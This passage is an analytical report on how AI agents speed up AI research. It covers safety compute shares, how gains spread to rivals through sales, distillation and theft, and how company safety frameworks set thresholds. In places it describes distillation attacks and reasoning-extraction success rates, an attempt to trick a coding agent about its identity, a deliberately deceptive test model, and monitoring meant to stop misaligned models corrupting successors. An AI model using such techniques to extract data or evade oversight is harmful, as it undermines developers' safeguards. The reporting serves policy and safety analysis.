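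The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left OpenAI, and the company broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20%. According to the same report, OpenAI had not made clear whether the team would receive the compute evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

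These accounts come from a departing leader and anonymous sources, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute the team used. But if the promise allowed the company to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could refuse requests in the first year without technically breaking that promise.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The share was about 12% for the AI-driven part of that R&D. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

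Anthropic uses 6% of its R&D compute for safety and almost 16 times as much for other work. In AI-driven work, the safety share is 12%, so the ratio is a little over seven to one. The share is probably higher there partly because safety research tends to need a lot of labour and little compute, so agents can do more of it without large training runs. If the share of agents working on safety were also 12%, that would be about 3,600 of the 30,000 agents at work in Anthropic at any one time in August. This is a rough guess, because the percentage measures compute and comes from a different month.

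Anthropic calls both percentages conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic also says compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. This is a fair point about human-led research, but it weakens as agents take over the labour, since their labour is itself compute.

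The figures cover one week, so they can't show a trend. A single large training run can also lower safety's share of compute while it runs, even if the safety teams' work hasn't changed.

It is also unclear how much of the 6% is research. Ghaffary describes the money as going to "safety monitoring", whereas the other accounts refer to safety work more broadly. Anthropic checks each action its agents propose on its main internal platform before it is carried out, which amounted to over a billion decisions in August. If the compute for those checks counts as safety work, safety's share could rise just because the company runs more agents, with no extra alignment research. If it doesn't count, Anthropic spends more on safety than the 6% implies.

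A percentage is also hard to interpret without the total. If Anthropic doubles its R&D compute and keeps safety's share at 6%, its safety and capabilities teams both get twice as much compute. Outsiders can roughly estimate the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for R&D and for running their models.

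The other headline figures do not separate safety from capabilities. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, but Mint and Business Today give only one number for all of it. The overall figure could be 26% if Claude led 30% of capabilities research and 5% of safety research, or if it led 26% of each. Anthropic built the index by examining internal documents and Slack messages, so it could probably calculate a separate figure for safety.

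According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic used nine agents in parallel for its April 2026 test of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They worked for over 800 hours in total. At August's rate, Anthropic's agents do 800 hours of work in about a minute and a half. The project was a demonstration and only part of Anthropic's safety research, but it shows that a useful safety result can take little agent time.

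Mathur reports that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November 2026, mostly from teams that work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and running models. It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. These transfers could matter more than compute if safety research is mainly short of experienced people. But safety's share of the staff can't be worked out without the size of the teams before and after, and some of the people moved to computer security instead of alignment.

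OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published comparable figures for compute or agent time. Outsiders have tried counting publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* collects 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and uses a language model to sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other research. But companies have commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their best training methods secret, so safety's share of publications is probably much higher than its share of the work. Counting publications also gives a week's work the same weight as a year's.

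### Safety work that also improves the product

Anyone checking a developer's figures has to agree with it about what counts as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a technique that is hard to classify, since it came partly out of alignment research and is now used in commercial products. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described it as one of the standard techniques "used to improve AI and make it safer".

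Christiano defended his part in this work in January 2023. He argued that researchers needed a simple working method before they could study the harder problems of supervising AI, and that companies would have adopted something similar anyway. He also thought that safety researchers do little to advance capabilities by accident, since they are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Critics replied that the technique had made ChatGPT possible, and that ChatGPT had drawn huge investment into AI.

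Christiano's argument that companies would have done such work anyway also weakens the case for counting it as safety. A company that would have paid for a method to improve its product hasn't necessarily done anything extra for safety by charging it to the safety budget. Christiano also warned against treating progress on human feedback as progress on alignment. He wanted people to judge the research by whether it addressed a real alignment problem, which is harder to determine than which team did the work.

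The same difficulty affects work in 2026. An automated reviewer at Anthropic, a version of Claude, checks every proposed change to the company's code. The Next Web reports that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chat service. The reviewer protects against errors that agents introduce, but it also relieves one of the main bottlenecks in Anthropic's research, human code review. Anthropic is also improving its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, to make the models better aligned. A model that can't cheat on its training tasks is safer and also more useful to customers.

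Computer security is another ambiguous case. Protecting a model from theft stops dangerous groups from getting it and keeps the company's trade secrets from competitors.

Some work clearly belongs to safety. In 2023, a Vox reporter watched Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, plan a model that would secretly try to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible while pretending to pursue another goal. He wanted to see whether ordinary training would remove the deception. Nobody would buy that model, so a developer could report work of this kind separately from work that also improves its products. The figure for the first kind would be smaller, but it would better measure how much safety work the company does that the market wouldn't pay for anyway.

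But developers decide for themselves what counts as safety research, and a broad definition makes them look better. If safety research takes up 6% of a company's compute and work on making agents reliable takes up another 10%, the company could truthfully report either 6% or 16%, depending on whether it counts the reliability work as safety. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post critical of Anthropic, makes a similar complaint about the company's exemption of safety work from a new waiting period. It notes that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

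Independent evaluators could reduce this problem. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. They could read the code for a random sample of jobs labelled as safety and decide whether they agree with the label. The public would still depend on what the company let them publish, and Anthropic's McCandlish has acknowledged that the redactions in METR's report make it harder for others to check. But competitors would learn much less from a single percentage for safety than from the details Anthropic removed from that report.

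### Measurements that would help

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of automated AI research. Seven of them could help show how developers divide this research between safety and capabilities, or whether safety teams benefit from it as much as other teams.

| Measurement | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of agents on research tasks | Whether agents improve faster at capabilities tasks than at safety tasks | Few tests cover safety research |
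| Trials comparing people, agents and mixed teams | The same, measured against human researchers | Expensive, and results vary with people's skill |
| Staff surveys | Whether safety teams report as much uplift as other teams | People judge their own uplift badly |
| Time tracking | How long researchers spend checking agents' work | Privacy, and it misses time spent thinking |
| Number of researchers on each team | How many people work on safety | Numbers also change for unrelated reasons |
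| How a company divides its compute | Where the chips go | The proposed categories don't separate safety |
| Compute as a share of research spending | How far AI has replaced human labour in each kind of research, if calculated separately | Also rises when chips get more expensive |

Chan and colleagues divide compute by activity, such as pre-training, evaluation, experiments, running agents inside the company and serving customers. Safety research falls into several of these categories, so a company could report all of them accurately without revealing how much compute it uses for safety research. To show that, each job would also need a label for its purpose. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI to classify jobs and agents' logs automatically. The same software could add the purpose label, though outsiders would have to check how it handles ambiguous cases.

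Staff surveys would be the easiest place to start. Anthropic already polls its employees about uplift and could split the answers by team with almost no extra work. Polls are weak evidence about the size of the uplift, but if a safety team reported half the uplift that the pre-training team did, it would probably be getting less out of the agents.

Such a result would still leave the cause unclear. The safety team might have fewer agents or an older model, or its work might be harder to automate. Giving the team more resources would fix a shortage, but it would help much less if the work is harder to automate. Comparing the surveys with records of each team's compute could help distinguish these explanations.

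Companies would collect most of these numbers themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that they could understate how much they have automated to avoid government intervention. Companies would also be tempted to overstate safety's share. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations help to check the figures or collect them with a standard method. They consider the division of compute highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and strategy, so they suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. Those totals would not show which company devotes the least compute to safety, so a government that wanted to act on the numbers would need each company's figures.

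Good results could also do harm. Chan and colleagues note that if safety research seemed to be progressing well, developers might take more risks.

### Reserving a share of compute

A developer could commit a fixed share of its compute to safety research. The failure of OpenAI's promise to do this suggests some improvements. The company would define the share as a percentage of the compute it is using at any given time, so that the amount grows with its total, and report it every quarter using a published definition of safety research. It would also report how often it refused safety teams' requests for compute, to distinguish teams that were denied their full share from teams that never asked for it.

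For a company with Anthropic's July figures, raising safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 20% would more than triple the compute for safety and cut the compute for all other R&D by about 15%. That cut is the main commercial objection, because capabilities teams already have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company could instead use chips that now serve customers, but it would lose sales.

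Another objection is that safety teams might not use three times as much compute well. If researchers already struggle to check what agents produce, more agents could just add to the backlog. A company could deal with this by guaranteeing to meet safety teams' compute requests up to a limit. But a company that wanted to spend less on safety could then keep its safety teams too small to request much, so the guarantee would also have to include enough staff.

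### Early access to new models

Safety researchers could get each new model before anyone uses it to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a version of this with its 14-day waiting period, which exempts safety work. Two weeks is long enough for agents to complete several searches like those Chen and colleagues ran, but much too short for research that needs people to interpret ambiguous results.

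Early access is a smaller sacrifice for a developer than giving up a fifth of its compute, because capabilities teams can carry on with the previous model in the meantime. But the sacrifice grows with the improvement in each new model. Mathur reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that setbacks in launching models internally and commercially have led to "costly delays".

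Investors may mind delays less than this suggests. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the company's six-week delay became news. This is weak evidence, because index funds were due to buy the shares that day anyway.

Early access also does little for a safety team that has no chips to run the new model on. A company could offer early access without giving up much and gain a reputation for caution, while its safety teams wait as long for compute as they did before.

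### Winning over the people who allocate compute

Forethought recommends building support for automated safety research in advance among company leaders, governments and anyone else who may decide where compute goes. It expects those decisions to increasingly determine how fast each application improves once AI does much of the research. If leaders have already agreed to support automated safety research, it could be among the first fields to get large amounts of AI labour.

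OpenAI's experience is a strong reason to doubt that advance support is enough. In 2023 its chief scientist co-led the team, and the company had publicly announced its commitment. Within a year, the team's leaders had left and the team no longer existed. People who control compute face pressure from customers and competitors every week, and they can easily reinterpret a promise made before chips became scarce.

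Forethought also recommends preparation that doesn't depend on anyone's promise. Researchers can collect examples of good safety research, including notes and conversations that people normally throw away, and use them to train agents. They can write tests that measure how well agents do safety tasks, and divide their work into self-contained pieces with clear inputs and outputs. Companies have little commercial reason to do this, since customers don't pay for better alignment research, but outsiders can do much of it. This preparation would also strengthen safety teams' requests for compute, because leaders are more likely to give chips to a team that can use them at once.

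Another way to make support for safety research last is to give someone the power to enforce it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a single national AI project should have research agendas for using automated systems to improve safety, not just capabilities, and a board of technical experts with legal authority over the main decisions. The board could refuse to approve a new training run until safety teams had received their share. A government project would face less commercial pressure, but if it were set up to beat a rival country, there would be other reasons to put capabilities first.

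## How the speed-up reaches competing developers

A developer could give its safety teams all the agents and chips they ask for and still make the world less safe. Suppose its agents double the pace of both its capabilities research and its safety research, and its own models are no riskier than before. If the same tools or methods spread to a competitor that does little safety work, the competitor also reaches dangerous capabilities in half the time, but has hardly any safety research for the agents to speed up. The size of this effect depends on how easily such tools and methods spread between companies.

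### What Anthropic's redactions protect

Anthropic said it cut most of the strongest evidence from METR's report to prevent this kind of leak. METR quotes the company as saying that the cuts removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

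Mowshowitz quotes a list of what the evaluators saw, which suggests what such a roadmap would contain. It includes records of how much Anthropic had improved reinforcement learning and the first stage of training, and how much more it was getting out of its compute and data. If one idea in ten works, a company working alone runs about ten experiments for each success. A competitor that knows which idea worked runs only one, so it gets the same improvement with about a tenth of the experiment compute. Even a hint that most of the gains came from one stage of training would let it skip many failed experiments.

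The safety reason is plausible, but a company that cared only about profits would have made the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic's willingness to show the full report to people who don't build AI would be better evidence of its motives. Mowshowitz wants Congress to read it, under subpoena if necessary. That would restore some outside checking and keep the roadmap from competitors, provided nobody leaked it. An article in Lawfare raises concerns about a similar trade-off in bills that make developers publish their safety plans but let them remove trade secrets first.

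Competitors can still learn from METR's redacted public version that AI assistance has probably sped up Anthropic's progress a great deal. A developer that was unsure whether to buy its researchers more agent time now has a better reason to do so. But few of the leading companies needed persuading, because they already used their own agents heavily.

News that something works helps competitors more when the idea is new. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. Other developers learned from o1 that this approach worked, but not how to train such a model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its own reasoning model, R1, early the next year. It is hard to say how much the news about o1 helped DeepSeek, because US security agencies believe the company was also copying American models.

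### Selling the tools

Research skill spreads most simply when its owner sells access to it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its own software, and tried to trick the agent into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

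OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. But code for managing a training job looks much like code for managing any other large computing job, so a seller usually has to know who the customer is to enforce the rule. Customers can hide their identity by using intermediaries.

Sometimes a customer quickly becomes a competitor. Cursor, the AI code editor, offered its users models from several companies, including OpenAI. Shah and Kalia of Reuters report that SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced in June 2026 that it would buy the startup behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August. By June, SpaceX's AI arm had already spent months training a model with Cursor (Fortune, 2026).

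On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would get no newer models before then. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. It also said it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra.

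OpenAI did not say that it feared speeding up SpaceX's research. But a code editor can record what a model suggests and which suggestions the programmer keeps, which makes it a good place to learn from someone else's model. The cut-off only partly prevents this. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. IDC also thinks the move strengthens Codex, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for it as well.

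Price limits how much a competitor can gain by buying agents. In October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day. At that rate, a company with 100 researchers would pay about $60 million for 250 working days, which a large developer can afford but most small ones can't.

A bigger limit is that competitors can't buy the best models. The Indian Express reports that the gains METR described came from unreleased models. In Anthropic's staff polls, the best of these was rated as giving twice the uplift of Claude Mythos 5. If that is roughly right, then on Cotra's assumptions a competitor using Mythos 5 finds better methods about 70% as fast as it would with the newer model. The competitor may also have fewer chips to run agents on.

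Sales to potential competitors also help safety research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the research agent in a project to make models resist attacks. A company that refused to sell to anyone who might compete with it would cut off some safety researchers elsewhere.

### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can use a model's answers as training data, which is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distilling someone else's model without permission can give a company capabilities "in a fraction of the time", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy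 programmer could produce, so a single account might not have stood out.

Distillation matters more than ordinary sales for the spread of research skills. A company that rents a coding agent loses it when the seller closes the account, but a company that distils one keeps a model with some of the same skill, which it can run on its own chips, improve and use to build the next model. The American agencies list software engineering among the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax copied, and coding and agentic skills among those that StepFun, another Chinese developer, copied.

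Sources disagree about how much these companies gained. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside the developers' engineering, algorithms and data. An article in Just Security says that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being copied and how well the copier can use the data.

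The advisory also calls for some caution, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

Distillation can help a developer follow the leader, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the copier still needs compute. Reuters describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes distillation as one of the things that help China remain "an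 even faster follower".

Developers can also make copying harder. They mainly try to hide a model's full reasoning, because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, automated attacks recovered the hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the success rate of a second kind of attack fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

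Hiding the reasoning may help less than those numbers suggest, because a copier can still learn a great deal from what ordinary users see. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive security. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries. The first copy usually did better after the initial round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of compute OpenAI tested, and fell behind when they had less.

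One company's defences can also push distillers towards another company. Anthropic said early evidence showed its new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources then told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models by distillation. The agencies recommend that American companies share what they know about suspicious accounts, which would make it harder to switch between suppliers.

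Distillation passes on a model's skills but not the safeguards around them. A model that learns to find software flaws from another model's answers does not inherit the filters that stopped the first one from helping attackers. The copy's safeguards therefore start out behind its capabilities, even if the original developer's safety work kept pace.

### Papers and people

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Leading companies have since become more careful about what they publish. Around the time of the first ChatGPT boom, Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. Companies still publish much of their safety research, so papers may now spread safety methods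 more readily than the best training methods.

Chinese developers publish more than American ones and release many of their best models for anyone to download. An issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *Claude 4 Advances Code Gen, How DeepSeek Built V3 For $5.6m*, credits this openness with spreading knowledge faster. American developers can learn from these releases too, so a company in the lead may gain from a follower's work, especially from methods for getting more out of scarce chips.

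People who change jobs take their knowledge of methods with them. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees. Non-compete agreements are hard to enforce in China, according to the same newsletter, and California doesn't enforce them either. METR's data at Anthropic included figures attributing progress to particular members of staff, which would be at least as useful to a competitor's recruiters as to evaluators.

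A researcher who moves to a competitor may remember that a method worked and roughly how, but she can't lawfully take the code, the data or the records of failed experiments. Some of the best methods also work only at large scale, so a new employer with few chips may not be able to use what she knows. Staff moves can also help safety, since alignment researchers change jobs too.

### Theft

Stealing a model's weights is the only one of these routes that could give a competitor a complete unreleased model. None of the leading American developers appears to have reported such a theft. Theft of technical secrets is better documented. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for Chinese companies.

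Stolen files about methods or computing systems help a company build something similar if it already has researchers and chips. Stolen model weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model, but if the model is a good research agent, the thief can use it to improve its own methods.

A thief's supply of chips limits what it can do with stolen AI technology. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. A stolen research agent would run in far fewer copies in China, unless the thief took chips away from other uses, and testing its ideas would take longer. This would slow the thief's research considerably, but it would not stop the thief from using the same model for hacking, which needs far less compute than training a successor.

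### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, the ones anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. AISI put the gap at four to seven months on hacking tasks. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. These comparisons cover overlapping but different groups of models, and the gap is less than a year in all of them.

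Public comparisons of AI developers leave out the models that companies keep for themselves. If a follower is four months behind the best released model, and the leader's best in-house model is three months ahead of that one, the follower is seven months behind the leader. A government or a follower that looked only at released models would underestimate the gap.

The gap between two developers can also stay the same in months while both speed up. If a leader doubles its pace and a follower stays six months behind, the follower must have doubled its pace too, and the leader is now twice as far ahead in terms of progress. 80,000 Hours says Chinese developers are still about six months behind, almost two years after DeepSeek's breakthrough. If the leading American developers have sped up over that time, Chinese developers probably have too, whether by copying, buying American tools or doing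 their own research.

### How a lead shrinks

When competitors' research speeds up, a careful developer's lead lasts less time. Suppose the developer is ahead by as much progress as a company used to make in 12 months, and then stops improving its models to work on safety. A competitor still moving at the old pace takes 12 months to catch up. If the research tools spread and the competitor moves twice as fast, it catches up in six.

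The alternative is for the leader to keep going at twice the old pace for another year before it stops. Its lead at the end of that year depends on how much of the speed-up the competitor has picked up:

| Competitor's pace, compared with the old pace | Months to draw level if the leader stops now | Months to draw level if the leader first spends a year at double pace |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 | 24 |
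| 1.5 times | 8 | 12 |
| 2 times | 6 | 6 |

If none of the speed-up leaks, the extra year doubles how long the leader can stop before its competitor catches up. If half of it leaks, the leader can stop for 12 months at the end of the year, the same as if neither company had sped up. If all of it leaks, the leader can stop for only six months, however long it keeps going first, and the year brings both companies closer to dangerous capabilities by two years of progress at the old pace.

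The table assumes that the competitor's pace is fixed, but followers can often move faster than leaders because they copy methods that someone else has already tested. This shortens the lead. Followers may also slow down as they get close and run out of things to copy, which makes the lead harder to erase completely. The length of the lead can determine which safety work a leader has time to finish. The nine-month trial in the earlier 24-month example fits inside a 12-month lead but not a six-month one.

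## How safety frameworks and proposed laws treat research acceleration

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all count faster AI research as a danger in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which precautions a model's capabilities call for. The frameworks judge a model by how much it speeds up research, or by how much of a researcher's job it could do, rather than by coding skill itself. Their thresholds differ considerably.

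### Where the companies draw the line

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic could reach the threshold for automated research in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is to build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the company doesn't think its newest released model is close to this. The second, which measures acceleration rather than uplift, is for AI to double the company's pace, so that it makes two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

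Anthropic counts a doubling only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, as opposed to new staff or extra compute, and the trend looks likely to bring further acceleration. It compares its pace with both what it would expect if AI contributed little and the fastest sustained progress it has made without AI's help.

The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose a laboratory's best sustained pace without AI was ten points a year, but ideas have become harder to find and it would now manage only eight without AI. With AI, it gains 16 points a year. That is twice its current pace without AI but only 1.6 times its old best, so it stays below the threshold. Dangerous capabilities would still arrive much sooner than they would have without AI.

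OpenAI's 2025 framework has a self-improvement category with two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, compared with what researchers had in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. High calls for stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In the poll of 28 OpenAI researchers, 27 preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That comparison is close to the test for High, so the result suggests that the model had reached that level, though 28 stated preferences are weak evidence.

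Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels for machine-learning research. The first applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI development, and an early 2025 version gave doubling the pace as its example. The second applies when a model could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends tighter protection against model theft at both levels, and the tightest at the second.

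### Davidson's warning signs

Tom Davidson's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he called a rough research note, proposed a stricter scheme. It sets the danger line at AI that triples the pace of a company's software progress. Software progress here means better methods of every kind, including prompts and tools. At triple speed, a company that had been halving the compute needed for a given result every year would halve it every four months, an eightfold gain in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system.

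Davidson adds two warning signs, because a company that waited until its pace had tripled would find out too late. The first is three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020 to 2023 rate, in 18 months or less, with AI a plausible cause. He chose three years because a lucky streak is less likely to last that long. The second is one year's worth of progress in six months or less, with AI very likely to be the cause.

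The second sign is meant to catch a sudden jump. A company would give each new model perhaps ten research tasks, chosen so that a model that couldn't do five of them would be very unlikely to triple the pace. If the company sees either sign, it should pause unless it has protective measures in place. It should also pause, at least temporarily, if software progress has doubled and it doesn't yet know why.

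Davidson's doubling and Anthropic's are less alike than they look. He measures software progress alone, while Anthropic measures overall progress, part of which comes from buying more training compute. If better methods supplied between a half and two-thirds of the old growth, as Cotra assumed, all these lines can go on one scale:

| Line | Overall progress, compared with the old pace | What should follow |
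|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level (2025) | About 1.2 times, if the extra engineer doubles each researcher's output | Stronger security |
| Davidson's warning sign | 1.5 to 1.7 times | A pause, unless protective measures are in place |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 times | Monitoring, security and alignment work |
| Google DeepMind's first level (early 2025) | For example, 2 times | Stronger security |
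| Davidson's danger line | 2 to 2.3 times | The same measures, already working |
| OpenAI's Critical level (2025) | 5 times | A halt until OpenAI has adequate safeguards |

Anthropic's threshold is therefore close to the point that Davidson considered very dangerous, not to his warning sign. In August 2026 Anthropic privately estimated its acceleration at just below a factor of two. Under Davidson's scheme, Anthropic would probably have already passed the warning sign, although he used an earlier baseline and the conversion is rough.

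His protective measures are also more demanding. The company would need security good enough to stop both a well-resourced government and the company's own best AI systems from stealing or tampering with its models. It would need enough alignment work, confinement and monitoring to keep a misaligned model from corrupting the training of its successors. An outside organisation would have to approve major decisions, including any to improve capabilities rapidly. He is less sure that a company should also use more than twice as much compute to run agents for alignment as for capabilities. Anthropic's reported 12% for safety in its AI-driven research is far below that.

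Anthropic's plans for the threshold overlap with the first two measures. According to Zinner, it aims to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal tests meant to find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes. Outsiders would review its risk reports, but Anthropic would not need their approval for its decisions. It recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

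Davidson would similarly let a company break its own speed limit, or its promise on alignment compute, if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, most of them could claim this exception most of the time.

### How Anthropic reached its threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in a May review that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. More seriously, its argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own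 tests, had since shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research. That evidence covered only one generation of models, and the gap in the argument would matter more as models became stronger.

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, reports that Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

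On 5 November, METR published its judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning line, and some reactions made stronger claims than that. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed by 15 July. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra looked at METR's later findings about October and thought Anthropic had crossed the line by then.

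Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its filings changed from week to week:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain (system card) |
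| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the company. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which the policy allows because it applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would choose its precautions too late.

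Basing the decision on expectations makes it harder to check. Anthropic removed its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment, and it has not stated which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Measurement wouldn't settle the matter either, because METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3, so it could be below or above two. A company in Anthropic's position could honestly have declared the threshold met in July or waited until the following year.

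False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the statement's appearance in a filing is some reason to believe it. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but "made a determination" is much more definite than the usual warning. It is less clear what the decision changed. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications", and two days later Zinner found no announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had been building some of the planned safeguards before it met the threshold, so part of the response may have come before then.

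### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay on slowing down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, he still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to move slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He wrote that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that the company is holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

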